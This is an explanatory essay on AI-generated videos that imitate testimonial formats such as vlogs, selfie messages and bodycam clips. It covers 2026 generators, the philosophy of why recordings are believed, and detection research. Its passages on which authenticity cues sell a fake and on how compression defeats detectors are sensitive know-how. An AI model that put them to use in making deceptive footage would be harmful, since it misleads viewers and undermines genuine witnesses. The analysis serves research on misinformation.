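# AI-Generated Video That Looks Like Testimony: Vlogs, Selfie Messages and Bodycam Clips

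## What counts as a testimonial format, and what generators can make

AI-generated video is footage that a computer model produces from a written description, a picture or another video, without a camera recording the scene. Much of it looks like film, animation or advertising, and viewers take it as such. Some of it copies plainer formats, such as a woman crying into her phone, a stranger answering a question on the pavement, or an arrest filmed by a police officer's chest camera. People ordinarily use these formats to tell others what happened to them or to show what happened in front of them. Viewers have long treated such videos as a kind of evidence, but a generator can now make them without a real person or event.

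### Formats and the signs viewers read

A *genre convention* is a recurring feature, such as a timestamp or a look into the lens, that viewers use to infer what kind of video they are watching. An *authenticity cue* is any feature that viewers treat, rightly or wrongly, as a sign that a camera really recorded the scene. The same feature can be both, as when a timestamp marks a clip as security footage and also suggests a real date. But a greeting to subscribers marks a clip as a vlog without doing much to show that it is real, and a stumble over a word may help convince viewers that a video in any genre is real.

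A *testimonial format* is a video form whose conventions present it as someone's own account or as an unedited recording of an event. These are the main ones:

- In a vlog, short for video blog, a person talks to regular viewers about their own life or opinions, usually facing the camera.
- A selfie message is a short address that people film of themselves with a phone, often in distress or excitement, for one recipient or for whoever will watch.
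- In a street interview, someone with a microphone stops passers-by and asks what they think or what they have seen.
- A bystander phone clip shows an event that the person filming happened upon, such as a fight or a fire.
- Bodycam footage comes from a camera on the uniform of a police officer or other official, and shows an encounter from the wearer's position.
- A doorbell or security camera records from a fixed point with nobody behind it, and often prints the date and time on the picture.

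In a vlog or selfie message, someone speaks to the camera, and the viewer has to decide whether to believe them. Bodycam and doorbell footage is presented as the recording of a device that was running anyway, so there seems to be nobody to disbelieve. Street interviews and bystander clips combine the two. A bystander's clip of a fire, for example, shows the event and often includes the voice of the person filming.

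"Testimonial" describes a video's format, not its truth or its maker's intentions. A sincere vlog, a comedy sketch styled as a vlog and an AI-generated vlog are therefore all testimonial. A television news report is not, because an organisation presents edited material under its own name. People fake news reports too, but a viewer who believes one is trusting the broadcaster it appears to come from.

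### Deepfakes, inventions and altered footage

Public discussion often uses the word "deepfake" for any deceptive AI video, which runs together three different things.

A deepfake of a real, named person shows them saying or doing something they never said or did. That person can deny it, and journalists can compare the clip with genuine recordings or find out where the person was at the time.

Altered footage is a real recording in which somebody has changed the words, removed an object or added a figure. An original exists, at least for a while, and anyone who finds it can compare the two.

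A clip of a wholly invented person or event has neither safeguard. If a generated nurse weeps about conditions in an unnamed hospital, no real nurse will come forward to say that she never spoke those words, and there is no original clip to find in an archive. A checker has to show that nothing of the kind happened, which is harder when the clip is vague about time and place. For this reason, invention is the main concern with testimonial formats. Viewers don't know the person on screen, so any trust they place in the clip has to come from how it looks and sounds and from who shared it.

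In practice, the three kinds of fake overlap. An invented bodycam clip may show a real politician, and one product can make all three. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that combines images, audio, video and text into a video, which the user can then edit through conversation. The Chinese-language announcement, Google's *隆重推出 Gemini Omni*, also covers Avatars, a feature that lets users create a digital version of themselves with their own looks and voice. At that point, Google was still testing tools for changing the speech in a video and had not yet released them to the public.

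### How a text-to-video model works

A text-to-video model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a clip. Its developer first trains it on a very large number of videos, many with text descriptions, so that it learns which shapes, movements and sounds tend to go with which words. The most common design starts with random noise, like the snow on an untuned television, and removes it in steps. At each step, the model calculates what a video that fits the prompt would look like and shifts the frames slightly toward it. It works on many frames together, which helps keep a face the same throughout the clip. Several recent systems generate sound and picture together so that lips and words match.

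The model generates a clip without recording any scene. It reproduces genre conventions just as it reproduces brickwork or rain, as patterns common in videos of a certain kind. Security footage in the training data usually has a date in the corner, so a generated clip in that style will tend to have one too. The date looks like information to a viewer, but it does not correspond to any real event.

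### From Veo 3 to the end of Sora

People began using these formats as soon as the tools could produce them. Google announced Veo 3, a video model that also generates speech and sound, in May 2025. Within days Gizmodo described a flood of imitation internet video, including a phone unboxing, street interviews, a comedian's routine and a game stream with a player's picture in the corner. The writer found none of the clips perfect but thought that most people scrolling through a feed would not notice. That is one journalist's impression, and nobody tested it. The article does show that users asked for everyday online formats without prompting from the company, mostly for fun. Gizmodo considered the clips harmless junk but still wanted watermarks as an easy first step against misinformation.

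Many of the best-known cases involve Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI presented the original model in February 2024 and released Sora 2, along with a separate Sora app, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists synchronised dialogue and sound effects among the new model's features. In the *Sora 2 System Card*, a safety document published the same day, OpenAI added more accurate physics and sharper realism to the list, and acknowledged that these abilities required it to consider new risks.

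OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the app launched. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. A clip from the summer of 2026 could therefore still have come from Sora, and clips that users had already saved remained after the service closed.

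Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. The newsletter described the closure as part of a wider cull of "side projects" that used a great deal of server capacity, which would mean that computing power was a bigger reason for it than misuse. OpenAI's launch page, however, carries a notice that Sora is no longer available. 杨 reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that part of the demand for Sora had meanwhile moved to Chinese services.

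### The leading systems in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a user could generate in one pass a 15- to 30-second clip with a talking person in it. That is long enough to show someone making an accusation, or a traffic stop turning into an arrest.

Google's system made clips at the shorter end of the range. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version on 5 November that natively generates and edits 15-second videos and costs 30% less than before. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), on the technology site Android Authority, reported that clips were now 50% longer and that Google promised more natural speech. At first, people needed Google's Ultra subscription to use the new version in the Gemini app, but those without one could try some of the new functions in two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids.

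In July, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had doubled the limit for a single pass from 15 seconds to 30. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced the new model, Seedance 2.5, which generates picture and sound together. Users can extend a clip repeatedly, to several minutes, with the same characters and setting throughout. The company said it had worked on skin, eyes, lighting and colour saturation to reduce the artificial look of AI video. It demonstrated the model with a pop concert, a chase through a subway and a scene from Peking opera, and named film and advertising as the intended professional uses. But an artificial sheen on the skin is also one of the things that might make a viewer doubt a selfie message, so reducing it removes a warning sign.

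Kling 4.0 comes from a subsidiary of Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video company. 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, reported for the Chinese site DoNews that it launched on 15 October, makes up to 30 seconds of video in one generation and can extend a clip to two minutes. In a description that 杨 (2026) reproduced before the launch, in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*, the maker emphasises speech, promising a closer match between lips and voice and stereo sound nearer to what a microphone would pick up on location. The maker lists nine languages, including English, Hindi and Spanish, and accents and dialects that include Sichuanese, Cantonese and Indian English. For testimonial formats, the accents may matter more than the picture resolution, since a viewer who hears a regional accent is likely to assume that the speaker comes from that region.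 gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026) rated the model's quality as level with that of its main rivals.

Makers choose their own examples, so a test by an outsider is useful. For *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (DoNews, 15 November 2026), a reporter gave the same prompts to Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and two other Chinese models, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. One prompt called for a poor young man who weeps, believes he has won the lottery, sees that his ticket has expired and smiles bitterly. Seedance did best, with a convincing tremble around the mouth. Kling also did well, but the face twisted too far in the moment of joy. Wan produced the tears but not the smile.

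The models did worse on physical events. None of the four showed a fork winding up spaghetti as prompted. Kling and Seedance came close to the real motion of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls, but in Vidu's and Wan's clips the balls flew about. In Kling's clip of a staged fight, clear spectacle lenses broke into black splinters.

This was one reporter's judgement of a small number of clips, so it cannot settle which model is best, but it is more informative about where the models fail. The errors came mostly where objects collide, bend or break, and much less in faces. Looking for impossible physics can therefore help a viewer judge a clip of a brawl, but it is of very little help with a clip of somebody sitting still and talking.

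According to the same article, Vidu Q4 Preview sold for as little as 0.09 yuan a second, so its longest clip, 16 seconds, could cost less than 1.5 yuan, or about 20 US cents. Failed attempts add to that, and the reporter had spent about 100 yuan after only a few videos. Even so, price no longer stops many people from making these videos.

Some of the strongest models are also open-weight, which means that their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking in which at least one such model was among the top three for quality. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, where people compare clips without knowing which model made them and choose the one they prefer. These votes do not measure whether people would believe a clip is real, and a voter may well choose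 a more beautiful clip over one that could pass for a phone recording. But the ranking does show that quality near the top no longer depends on access to a company's servers. A company therefore cannot refuse prompts given to a copy on somebody else's computer, as it can on its own service.

### Sensitive subjects and the two questions

Most generated vlogs and street interviews are about trivial things. Problems arise when they cover a *sensitive subject*, an event or group about which a false recording could affect safety, rights, votes or the memory of victims. Developers have two main ways to show where a video came from. A *watermark* is a visible or hidden mark in a video that shows a model generated it. Google, for example, puts a hidden watermark called SynthID in every Omni video. *Provenance data* is signed information that accompanies a file and records how it was made and edited.

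To find out whether testimonial formats raise belief, researchers would have to compare them with the same claims presented in other formats. A fake bodycam clip that fools a million people shows that generated video can deceive, but not how much the bodycam look contributed. The same people might have believed the claim as a written post.

Should developers take the format into account, and treat a request for a survivor's tearful selfie message about a massacre differently from a request for an animated film about the same massacre? Even firm evidence that the format makes people more likely to believe a video would not settle this, because the answer also depends on who else asks for such videos and why, and on how much a refusal achieves when a comparable model is free to download.

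## Why recordings and witnesses are believed

Recordings and witnesses give us different grounds for belief. A recording has *trace*, which means that the scene in front of the camera caused its content, whatever the operator believed. If a neighbour films a warehouse fire from her window, her clip may show the police a man with a petrol can whom she never noticed. When speakers tell us something, they give *assurance*, a personal undertaking that it is true, for which others can hold them to account. If the neighbour only tells the police that the fire was arson, they have to take her word for it, but they can come back to her if it turns out to be false.

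### Trace

In a 1945 essay on the photographic image, the French critic André Bazin attributed the authority of photographs to their being made by a machine rather than drawn by hand. He wrote that this gave photography "a quality of credibility absent from all other picture-making" (quoted in Cohen and Meskin, 2004, *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*).

The American philosopher Kendall Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, argues that photographs are "transparent", meaning that people literally see things through them, as they do through a telescope. Had your great-grandmother smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have shown a smile. A faithful painter would have painted the smile too, but only by believing that she was smiling. If the painter had mistaken the smile for a frown, the portrait would show a frown. A camera records the scene without relying on anyone's beliefs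 about it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates Walton's view with Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria. On that view, anyone who looks at the 1865 photograph sees the dog herself, while the 1861 oil painting shows only the painter's impression of her.

Few philosophers accept that a photograph lets anyone see a dog that died in the nineteenth century. Cohen and Meskin object that a photograph carries no information about where its subject is in relation to the viewer. An image in a mirror or telescope does, because it changes when the viewer or the object moves. A photograph of someone's grandmother stays the same wherever they carry it, so it shows how she looked but not where she is. Cohen and Meskin think this is what makes photographs useful, since they work for people who are nowhere near the scene.

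In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton considers the objection that a footprint is produced as mechanically as a photograph, yet nobody sees a foot through it. A footprint is still good evidence. Whether we see through photographs therefore matters little to a viewer of bodycam footage, because a trace only has to depend on the scene, and both sides accept that photographs do.

Cohen and Meskin argue that people trust photographs because they sort pictures into familiar types and rely on what they believe about each type. People think of photographs as informative and of paintings as possibly not, so they don't treat a portrait as evidence even when it is as accurate as a photograph. Birdwatchers also trust the drawings in a field guide, because they recognise the style and know what such drawings are for. In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a later reply to a critic, Cohen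 and Meskin imagine someone who may ask one informant one question about a dog. An honest informant is of little use, however much she knows, if nobody can tell her apart from the charlatans.

Testimonial formats are types in this sense. A viewer recognises bodycam footage by its look and trusts it for that reason. Once a generator can produce the look, a genuine clip is like an honest informant among charlatans. It carries as much information about the scene as before, but the viewer can no longer tell it from a fake.

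Even a perfect trace shows only how things looked in front of the lens, not whether the people were acting or what happened before the recording began. According to one theory Rini mentions, the first shot in the Kennedy assassination came before Abraham Zapruder started filming, and the official investigators went wrong because they assumed his film covered all the shots. Viewers usually learn names, dates and reasons from a caption or a voice, which means relying on somebody's word.

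### Assurance

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice compared two ways of letting Mr X know that his wife is too friendly with Mr Y. One is to show him a photograph, and the other is to draw him a picture. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if somebody had left it in his room by accident, but the drawing works only if he understands that somebody is trying to tell him something.

Richard Moran built on this contrast in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005). A blush is evidence of embarrassment whether or not the person wants it to be. A speaker who tells someone something also gives evidence of what she believes, but she freely takes responsibility for its truth as well. On Moran's account, this responsibility is what gives the listener a reason to believe her. It also explains why people take disbelief personally. A listener who says "I'll treat your statement as one piece of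 data" has declined the speaker's assurance that it is true.

Jennifer Lackey objects in *Learning from Words* (2008) that an unreliable person's assurance doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. She adds that an eavesdropper seems to have as good a reason to believe the speaker as the listener does, though the speaker assured him of nothing. Viewers of a selfie message addressed to "everyone" are somewhere between listener and eavesdropper. One answer is that assurances do make truth more likely when speakers face consequences for saying something false. Rini, for instance, thinks that people tell the truth partly because they fear a reputation as "a liar or an idiot". But that works only if others can find out who the speaker is.

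Philosophers have long disagreed over whether testimony needs independent support. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a listener needs other grounds for trusting a speaker, such as the past record of similar speakers. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. Rini leaves the dispute open because she thinks it makes little difference to how people use testimony in ordinary life. It may also make little difference to how viewers judge a stranger's video. A reductionist will ask how often such videos have proved true. A non-reductionist will accept the video by default, but will have a reason to doubt it if invented people are common in the viewer's feed.

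### Presence and risk

Media scholars have asked what a speaker's presence at an event adds to their report of it. In his essay "Witnessing" (2001), John Durham Peters divides witnessing into seeing something and saying it. Witnesses can share only words about their experience, and Peters calls the resulting uncertainty a "veracity gap". Societies have tried to close this gap by binding testimony to the witness's body. Courts demand oaths and punish perjury, and religions honour martyrs who died rather than take back what they had said. Ancient Greek courts accepted the evidence of slaves only under torture, on the theory that pain forced out the truth. A witness to a disaster was there before the outcome was settled and could have been hurt. Someone who watches a live broadcast shares the moment but not the place, and someone who watches a recording shares neither.

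In *Seeing Things* (2000), John Ellis argues that film and television have made audiences into witnesses who can no longer claim they did not know, though they are safe and can do nothing about what they see. He also points out that camera images contain far more detail than any storyteller would think to include, which makes them feel like an encounter with the event.

Paul Frosh argues in "Telling Presences" (2006) that witnessing depends less on a guarantee that someone was there than on how a text leads its audience to imagine the lives of strangers. In *Media Witnessing* (2009), he and Amit Pinchevski distinguish witnesses who appear *in* the media, witnessing *by* the media, and audiences who become witnesses *through* the media. When a woman films herself on the roof of her flooded house, she is a witness *in* the media, her phone's recording is witnessing *by* the media, and her viewers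 become witnesses *through* the media.

Her message gives viewers both grounds for belief. The water behind her is trace. Her statement that the warning came too late is assurance, and by showing her face she takes some risk, if only of ridicule or an angry reply from the authorities. The two grounds support different claims. If she had filmed herself crying in a kitchen, the recording would show that she cried there, but viewers would have only her word for why.

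People believe bodycam footage mostly as a trace of what happened, because the camera was running anyway. The officer's comments and the word of the police department that releases the clip add some assurance.

A synthetic clip has neither of these grounds for belief. Its content comes from a prompt and the videos in the training data, and it would look the same if the event had gone differently or had never happened. The woman on the screen doesn't exist, so she can't vouch for what she says or face consequences if it is false. Someone who posts the clip with the words "this is my sister" does vouch for it, and others can hold that person responsible if they can identify them. Like Grice's drawing, a clip generated from an accurate report is as credible as its maker's word. On Frosh's account, a synthetic clip may still lead viewers to imagine a stranger's life, which would help explain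 why people can respond to it as they would to a real witness.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Recordings also support trust in testimony, because they can expose false testimony when other checks fail. Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop". In 1974 an Oval Office tape showed that Richard Nixon's denials about the Watergate cover-up were false. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied that he had sexually harassed a reporter, but she had recorded the interview on her phone, and he resigned.

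People also speak more carefully about public events because someone may have recorded what happened. Rini thinks this less visible effect is the more important one. In May 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just dismissed. No tapes appeared, and many observers took this as support for Comey, who had spoken out knowing that such tapes might exist.

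She fears a run of public disputes in which somebody plausibly dismisses a recording as fake. After enough of them, people would stop treating a recording as nearly equivalent to seeing an event themselves and would treat it as testimony, only as reliable as the reputation of whoever supplied it. Liars would then have less to fear, because they could dismiss genuine footage too.

Testimony has survived even though people have known for decades that photographs can mislead. Rini attributes this to video, because anyone who doubts a picture can ask for the footage. She also points to the time it took to fake video. In 2016, the Trump campaign responded to a claim that its manager had grabbed a reporter by saying that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two recordings from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have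 faked them overnight. By late 2026, that is no longer true. In 2019, Rini told Axios for its article *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* that 3D video might be the next backstop while it remained hard and expensive to make, but she was not sure there would be one.

Rini calls her claims about the consequences speculative, and she suspects, but has not measured, that recording has made people more truthful. Her examples also concern known people whose statements a tape could contradict, whereas a video of an invented nurse contradicts no real person's statements. It harms real nurses who film real conditions and find that their footage is no longer accepted as proof. Rini notes that phone videos of police violence have helped Black Americans confront a public that did not believe them. People in that position have the most to lose if recordings are trusted less.

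### How fakes weaken genuine videos

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, raises a similar worry without predicting how people will behave. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's notion of information to argue that fakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through Fallis's comparison with snakes. The bands of the venomous coral snake warn off predators, but they are a poorer sign of venom where harmless king snakes with similar bands are common, even though the coral snake is no less venomous.

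An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 0.10 chance that a police officer struck a prisoner during a certain arrest. If it happened, there is a 0.50 chance that a video like this one would turn up. If it did not happen, there is a 0.01 chance that a matching fake would turn up instead. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of the event after the viewer has seen the video:

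(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.050 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

Now suppose that generators become cheap and the chance of a matching fake rises to 0.10:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.050 / 0.140 ≈ 0.36

The video is the same in both cases, and may be genuine. In the first case it makes the event about 8.5 times as probable as before, and in the second about 3.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is a drop from about 3.1 bits of information to 1.8. The video is still evidence in the second case, because it raises the probability of the event from 0.10 to 0.36. But a viewer who was justified in believing it in the first case should now think the event probably didn't happen.

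These figures describe what viewers *should* conclude if they know how common fakes are. Viewers who think the rate is 0.10 when it is still 0.01 will have a confidence of only 0.36, although the evidence supports 0.85. This is the blanket distrust Rini describes, expressed in Fallis's terms, and talk of fakes alone could cause it.

Harris argues that fakes weaken a real video as evidence only if their content is relevantly similar, though he admits that it is hard to say what makes content relevant. Most deepfakes in circulation when he wrote were pornographic, and he argues that these hardly weaken a video of a politician giving a speech. Similarly, fake bodycam videos of arrests presumably weaken real ones but not a friend's birthday video.

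Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, grant that deepfakes may produce more false positives but use a fuller theory of animal signals to argue that the threat might still be negligible. This is possible, since belief should fall only from 0.85 to 0.83 if the chance of a matching fake rises from 0.01 to 0.011. Fallis's argument establishes the direction of the effect, but estimating its size requires evidence about how many fakes circulate and of what kind.

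### Trust in practices and sources

The chance that a video is fake also depends on where it comes from. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that believability is not necessarily a matter of technical quality. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, centres his reply to Rini on social practice. Rini contrasts seeing for oneself with trusting another person, but Habgood-Coote thinks this leaves out reliance on a group of people who keep to shared rules. Someone who reads a thermometer trusts nobody in particular, but depends on the people who designed and maintain it. Similarly, he argues, people could trust news photographs because newspapers punished photographers who altered them.

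One view is that recordings never had any authority of their own to lose, and that deepfakes reduce the reliability of a practice people were already abusing. The history of faked images supports this view. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits", a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, Eugène Appert combined posed actors with the heads of real people to produce scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, with dates and lists of names. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. Newspapers routinely altered their pictures until journalists, and then press photographers, turned "faker" into an insult.

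This reply barely weakens Fallis's argument, which was always about degree. But Habgood-Coote's point improves the example, because a single rate of 0.10 hides large differences between sources. If a news organisation checks its footage well enough to keep the chance of a matching fake at 0.01, its viewers can remain 0.85 confident in what the video shows. If the chance is 0.20 on an anonymous account, people who see the same video there should be about 0.22 confident.

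Rini has to concede more, because her argument requires recordings to have an authority independent of testimony. Habgood-Coote suggests that people may instead check different sources against one another, in which case weaker recordings would be a loss but not a catastrophe. Part of her argument still holds, because a bodycam clip can keep a police officer honest if it is hard to explain away, even if it isn't beyond all doubt. Cheap fakes make real clips easier to explain away.

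Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is out of date. He describes the crude 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky and stresses how much skill and source material a convincing deepfake took. Current generators need only a written prompt and cost very little to use. His argument about practices doesn't depend on deepfakes being hard to make, but it requires people who can enforce the rules. A newspaper could dismiss a photographer who faked a picture because it knew who had taken it. Selfie messages and bystander clips often reach viewers through strangers' accounts, with no editor and no name attached.

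Habgood-Coote gives an example of enforcement without employers. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which people used to call out Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black users. But a single clip reposted without its source usually lacks the history of posts that people can examine on an account.

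## How vlogs, selfie messages and bodycam clips signal that they are real

A viewer who finds a reposted clip with no name attached has little to judge it by except the clip itself. Many of the features that make vlogs, selfie messages and bodycam clips look real began as side effects of how people filmed them. A police camera cuts off faces because it sits on an officer's chest, and phone video shakes because someone is holding the phone. Viewers learned to infer from these side effects how a clip was filmed.

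### The vlog and the selfie message

Vloggers and people filming selfie messages look into the lens. Actors in feature films avoid it, and guests in a news interview usually look at the interviewer, so for most of television's history the people who looked straight at viewers were presenters. When a private person did it, viewers could infer that there was no interviewer and probably no crew. The look also feels like eye contact. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television hosts who chatted to the camera gave viewers a feeling of acquaintance, which they called para-social interaction. Regular viewers of a vlog have some basis for that feeling, because they can compare today's video with last month's, but a stranger's selfie message can prompt it in people who have never seen the sender before.

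In video shot at arm's length, the face is large and slightly distorted, one shoulder extends toward the camera, and the background sways. These features once meant that the speaker was also filming. That seemed to rule out a director, though a friend behind the phone could always have suggested lines.

Hesitation implied that the speaker had no script and had kept the first take. It was a stronger sign in a selfie message than in a vlog, because vloggers routinely cut out their pauses and viewers accept the resulting jumps. Tears implied a feeling too strong to control, since most people can't cry at will, though trained actors can. Video generators now produce tears too.

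Some selfie messages begin with words like "Mum, if you see this". Viewers seem to be overhearing a private message, and someone speaking to their mother has no obvious reason to perform for strangers. The words also imply that the mother exists and that a reporter could in principle find her.

### The street interview

In street interviews, a visible microphone suggested that somebody was willing to be seen asking the question, often on behalf of a broadcaster or channel. Passers-by in the background suggested a public place, where other people could have confirmed that the interview happened. When someone misheard the question or glanced at a friend before answering, viewers could infer that nobody had prepared the answer. Viewers tend to take the person being interviewed as a sample of what ordinary people think.

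Genuine street interviews were already weak evidence of what people on the street think, because the selection of clips can misrepresent them even when every speaker is a real stranger giving a real opinion. An editor who collected forty answers may have used the four funniest or angriest, and viewers can't tell from the finished video what was left out.

### Bodycam footage

A body camera films from chest height, so it often shows people from below or loses them when the officer turns. The wearer appears only as a voice and a pair of hands, and viewers see the encounter from the wearer's position, which affects how they assign blame. The awkward view suggests that nobody composed the shot. Radio chatter suggests that the officer is on duty and that colleagues know about the incident.

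On a genuine recording, the text in the corner is copied from data held by the camera. The manual for a system from the camera maker Axis lists the user's name and ID among the details that the camera can superimpose on the picture. New York Courts' *Device Audit Trail*, an exhibit from a criminal case, shows a log from an Axon Body 3, a common police model. It records the camera being switched on, the battery level, each button press and the start of the recording, which gets an evidence number. A lawyer can ask for that log, but somebody watching on a phone sees only the text, which a generated video can imitate without having a log.

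According to a manual for an older Axon camera, the device continually stores recent video without sound and saves it when the officer presses the button, so the first 30 seconds of a recording are silent. To viewers who knew this, a silent opening implied that the camera had been running before anyone decided to record.

Bodycam footage was still not neutral. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes officers who play to the camera, such as a New Jersey officer who shouted "Stop resisting!" while beating a driver named Marcus Jeter in 2012. Police departments also choose what to release. When the Las Vegas police published footage of a mass shooting, Columbia Journalism Review complained that no reporter asked why the police had selected that recording from what must have been dozens of hours. YouTube channels publish other clips, which they obtain through public records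 requests and edit lightly, according to The Week's *YouTube’s police bodycam channels have some worried about exploitation*.

Viewers also depend heavily on captions. *An Exploratory Study of Public Perceptions of Police Conduct* (Schneider, 2018) examined 87,691 comments on eight popular bodycam videos from one YouTube channel. Commenters repeatedly told one another to "read the description", which the channel had copied almost word for word from local news reports that relied largely on the police. One description said that a man shot by an officer was wanted as a suspect in a murder investigation, and several commenters went on to call him a murderer. The recordings were real, but these commenters took much of their meaning from the text underneath. Schneider warns that the findings may not apply more widely, and people who write comments are not typical viewers.

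### Why rough footage can look honest

The American film scholar Bill Nichols sorts documentaries into modes by how the film-maker relates to the subject. In the expository mode, the film-maker uses commentary to tell viewers what the pictures prove. In the observational mode, the film-maker watches without intervening. A participatory film-maker asks questions and appears in the film, and a performative one focuses on personal experience. Bodycam footage looks like an extreme case of observation, the street interview is participatory, and the vlog is mostly performative.

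Viewers expect different degrees of polish from each mode. A shaky, badly lit picture looks like incompetence in an expository film about the Roman army, but in observational footage of a riot it looks like the result of filming on the scene. Viewers therefore take poor quality as a sign of honesty only where they already expect the person filming to have had little control.

In "The Reality Effect" (1968), the French critic Roland Barthes explains why useless details can be convincing. In Gustave Flaubert's story "A Simple Heart", a barometer hangs above a piano. It doesn't advance the plot or tell readers much about its owner, and Barthes argues that its function is to signify "the real". A barking dog or a pile of laundry can do the same in a selfie message, because a liar would seem to have no reason to include it. But Barthes was writing about fiction, and the barometer makes Flaubert's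 story convincing even though it never existed. A video generator can add details like these as easily as it can add a date to security footage.

Scholars of amateur video have connected roughness with truth more directly. In *Freakshow* (2000), the British media scholar Jon Dovey argues that the low-grade video image had become television's favoured way of telling the truth, after a decade of programmes made with camcorders and surveillance footage. Kari Andén-Papadopoulos, in "Citizen Camera-Witnessing" (2014), writes about protesters who risk their lives to film state violence. The picture jolts when the person filming runs or falls, so it records that person's movements as well as the scene. It also shows the risk that Peters considers central to witnessing.

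These interpretations of films and videos explain how poor image quality can come to signal honesty, but they don't measure how many viewers take it that way.

### Low quality can also hide errors

Poor picture quality may also help a fake because blur and compression remove detail, including errors that might show the video was generated. A viewer could miss a malformed hand in shaky footage even if they trust such footage no more than a studio film.

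*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about human viewers. In the study, 271 people rated five-second silent clips of faces, some real and some deepfaked. Each clip had a high- and a low-resolution version with the same content. Participants' AUC was more than 8 points higher on the high-resolution clips. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" rating than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The deepfakes were made with methods published between 2021 and 2024, and showed only faces, so the effect could be larger or smaller for an AI-generated video of an arrest.

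Detection software often has a similar weakness. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos after simulating the compression that clips undergo when people repost them. When each detector was set to wrongly flag at most 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. WaveRep, one of the best, fell from an AUC of 93 before compression to near guesswork after repeated compression, which erased the faint patterns it relies on. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports much less damage. At the strongest of three compression settings, its detector's average AUC stayed above 92 on one set of videos and hardly changed on another. Its test did not simulate repeated reposting, which probably explains part of the difference.

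Liu and colleagues also asked 212 students to judge 22 of their clips. The students did best on the clips chosen to represent compression, getting 65% right compared with 55% overall. One would expect the opposite if compression hides errors, but there were only four such clips.

Poor quality can also lead detectors to flag genuine footage as fake. The false-alarm rate of one detector, D3, rose by 39 percentage points when real videos had ordinary camera faults such as hunting autofocus or grain. *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) found that the real videos its detector mistook for fakes tended to be blurry or to have plain, textured backgrounds. The flaws in a frightened person's phone clip may therefore make people more likely to believe it but software more likely to flag it as fake.

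Even some detection software may treat roughness as a sign that a video is real. Two detectors that assess what a scene shows had detection rates about 14 and 13 percentage points lower when the fakes depicted security footage, war, crime, accidents or disasters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the videos' poor quality, chaotic movement and plausible stories, which resemble real footage of such events.

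### What happens when a cue becomes cheap

Signalling theory, used in economics and biology, explains when a signal can be trusted. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn something about applicants from their degrees even if the courses taught them nothing, provided that less able people find it harder to get a degree. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper describe another kind of reliable signal, the *index*, which is physically tied to what it indicates. A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach shows its size, because a smaller tiger can't reach that high.

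Authenticity cues used to be some evidence that a clip was real, partly because they came from the way it was filmed and partly because they were expensive to fake. The chest-height view came from a camera on a chest, and anyone who wanted to imitate an arrest needed people, uniforms and a car. Honest filmers paid nothing extra for these cues, while fakers had to pay a good deal. Faking a clip is worthwhile only if the faker expects to gain more than it costs to make. The fake Syrian film described below had about $54,000 of public funding, while a generated clip could cost 20 US cents or so by late 2026. A faker needs a serious purpose to spend $54,000, but a 20-cent clip is worth making even if it earns only a dollar in advertising, so cheap generation leads to fakes about small matters as well as large ones.

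If 90% of genuine phone clips shake and only 10% of fakes do, a shaky clip is nine times as likely to be genuine as fake, assuming equal numbers of each. Once 90% of fakes shake too, shaking no longer helps viewers tell the two apart.

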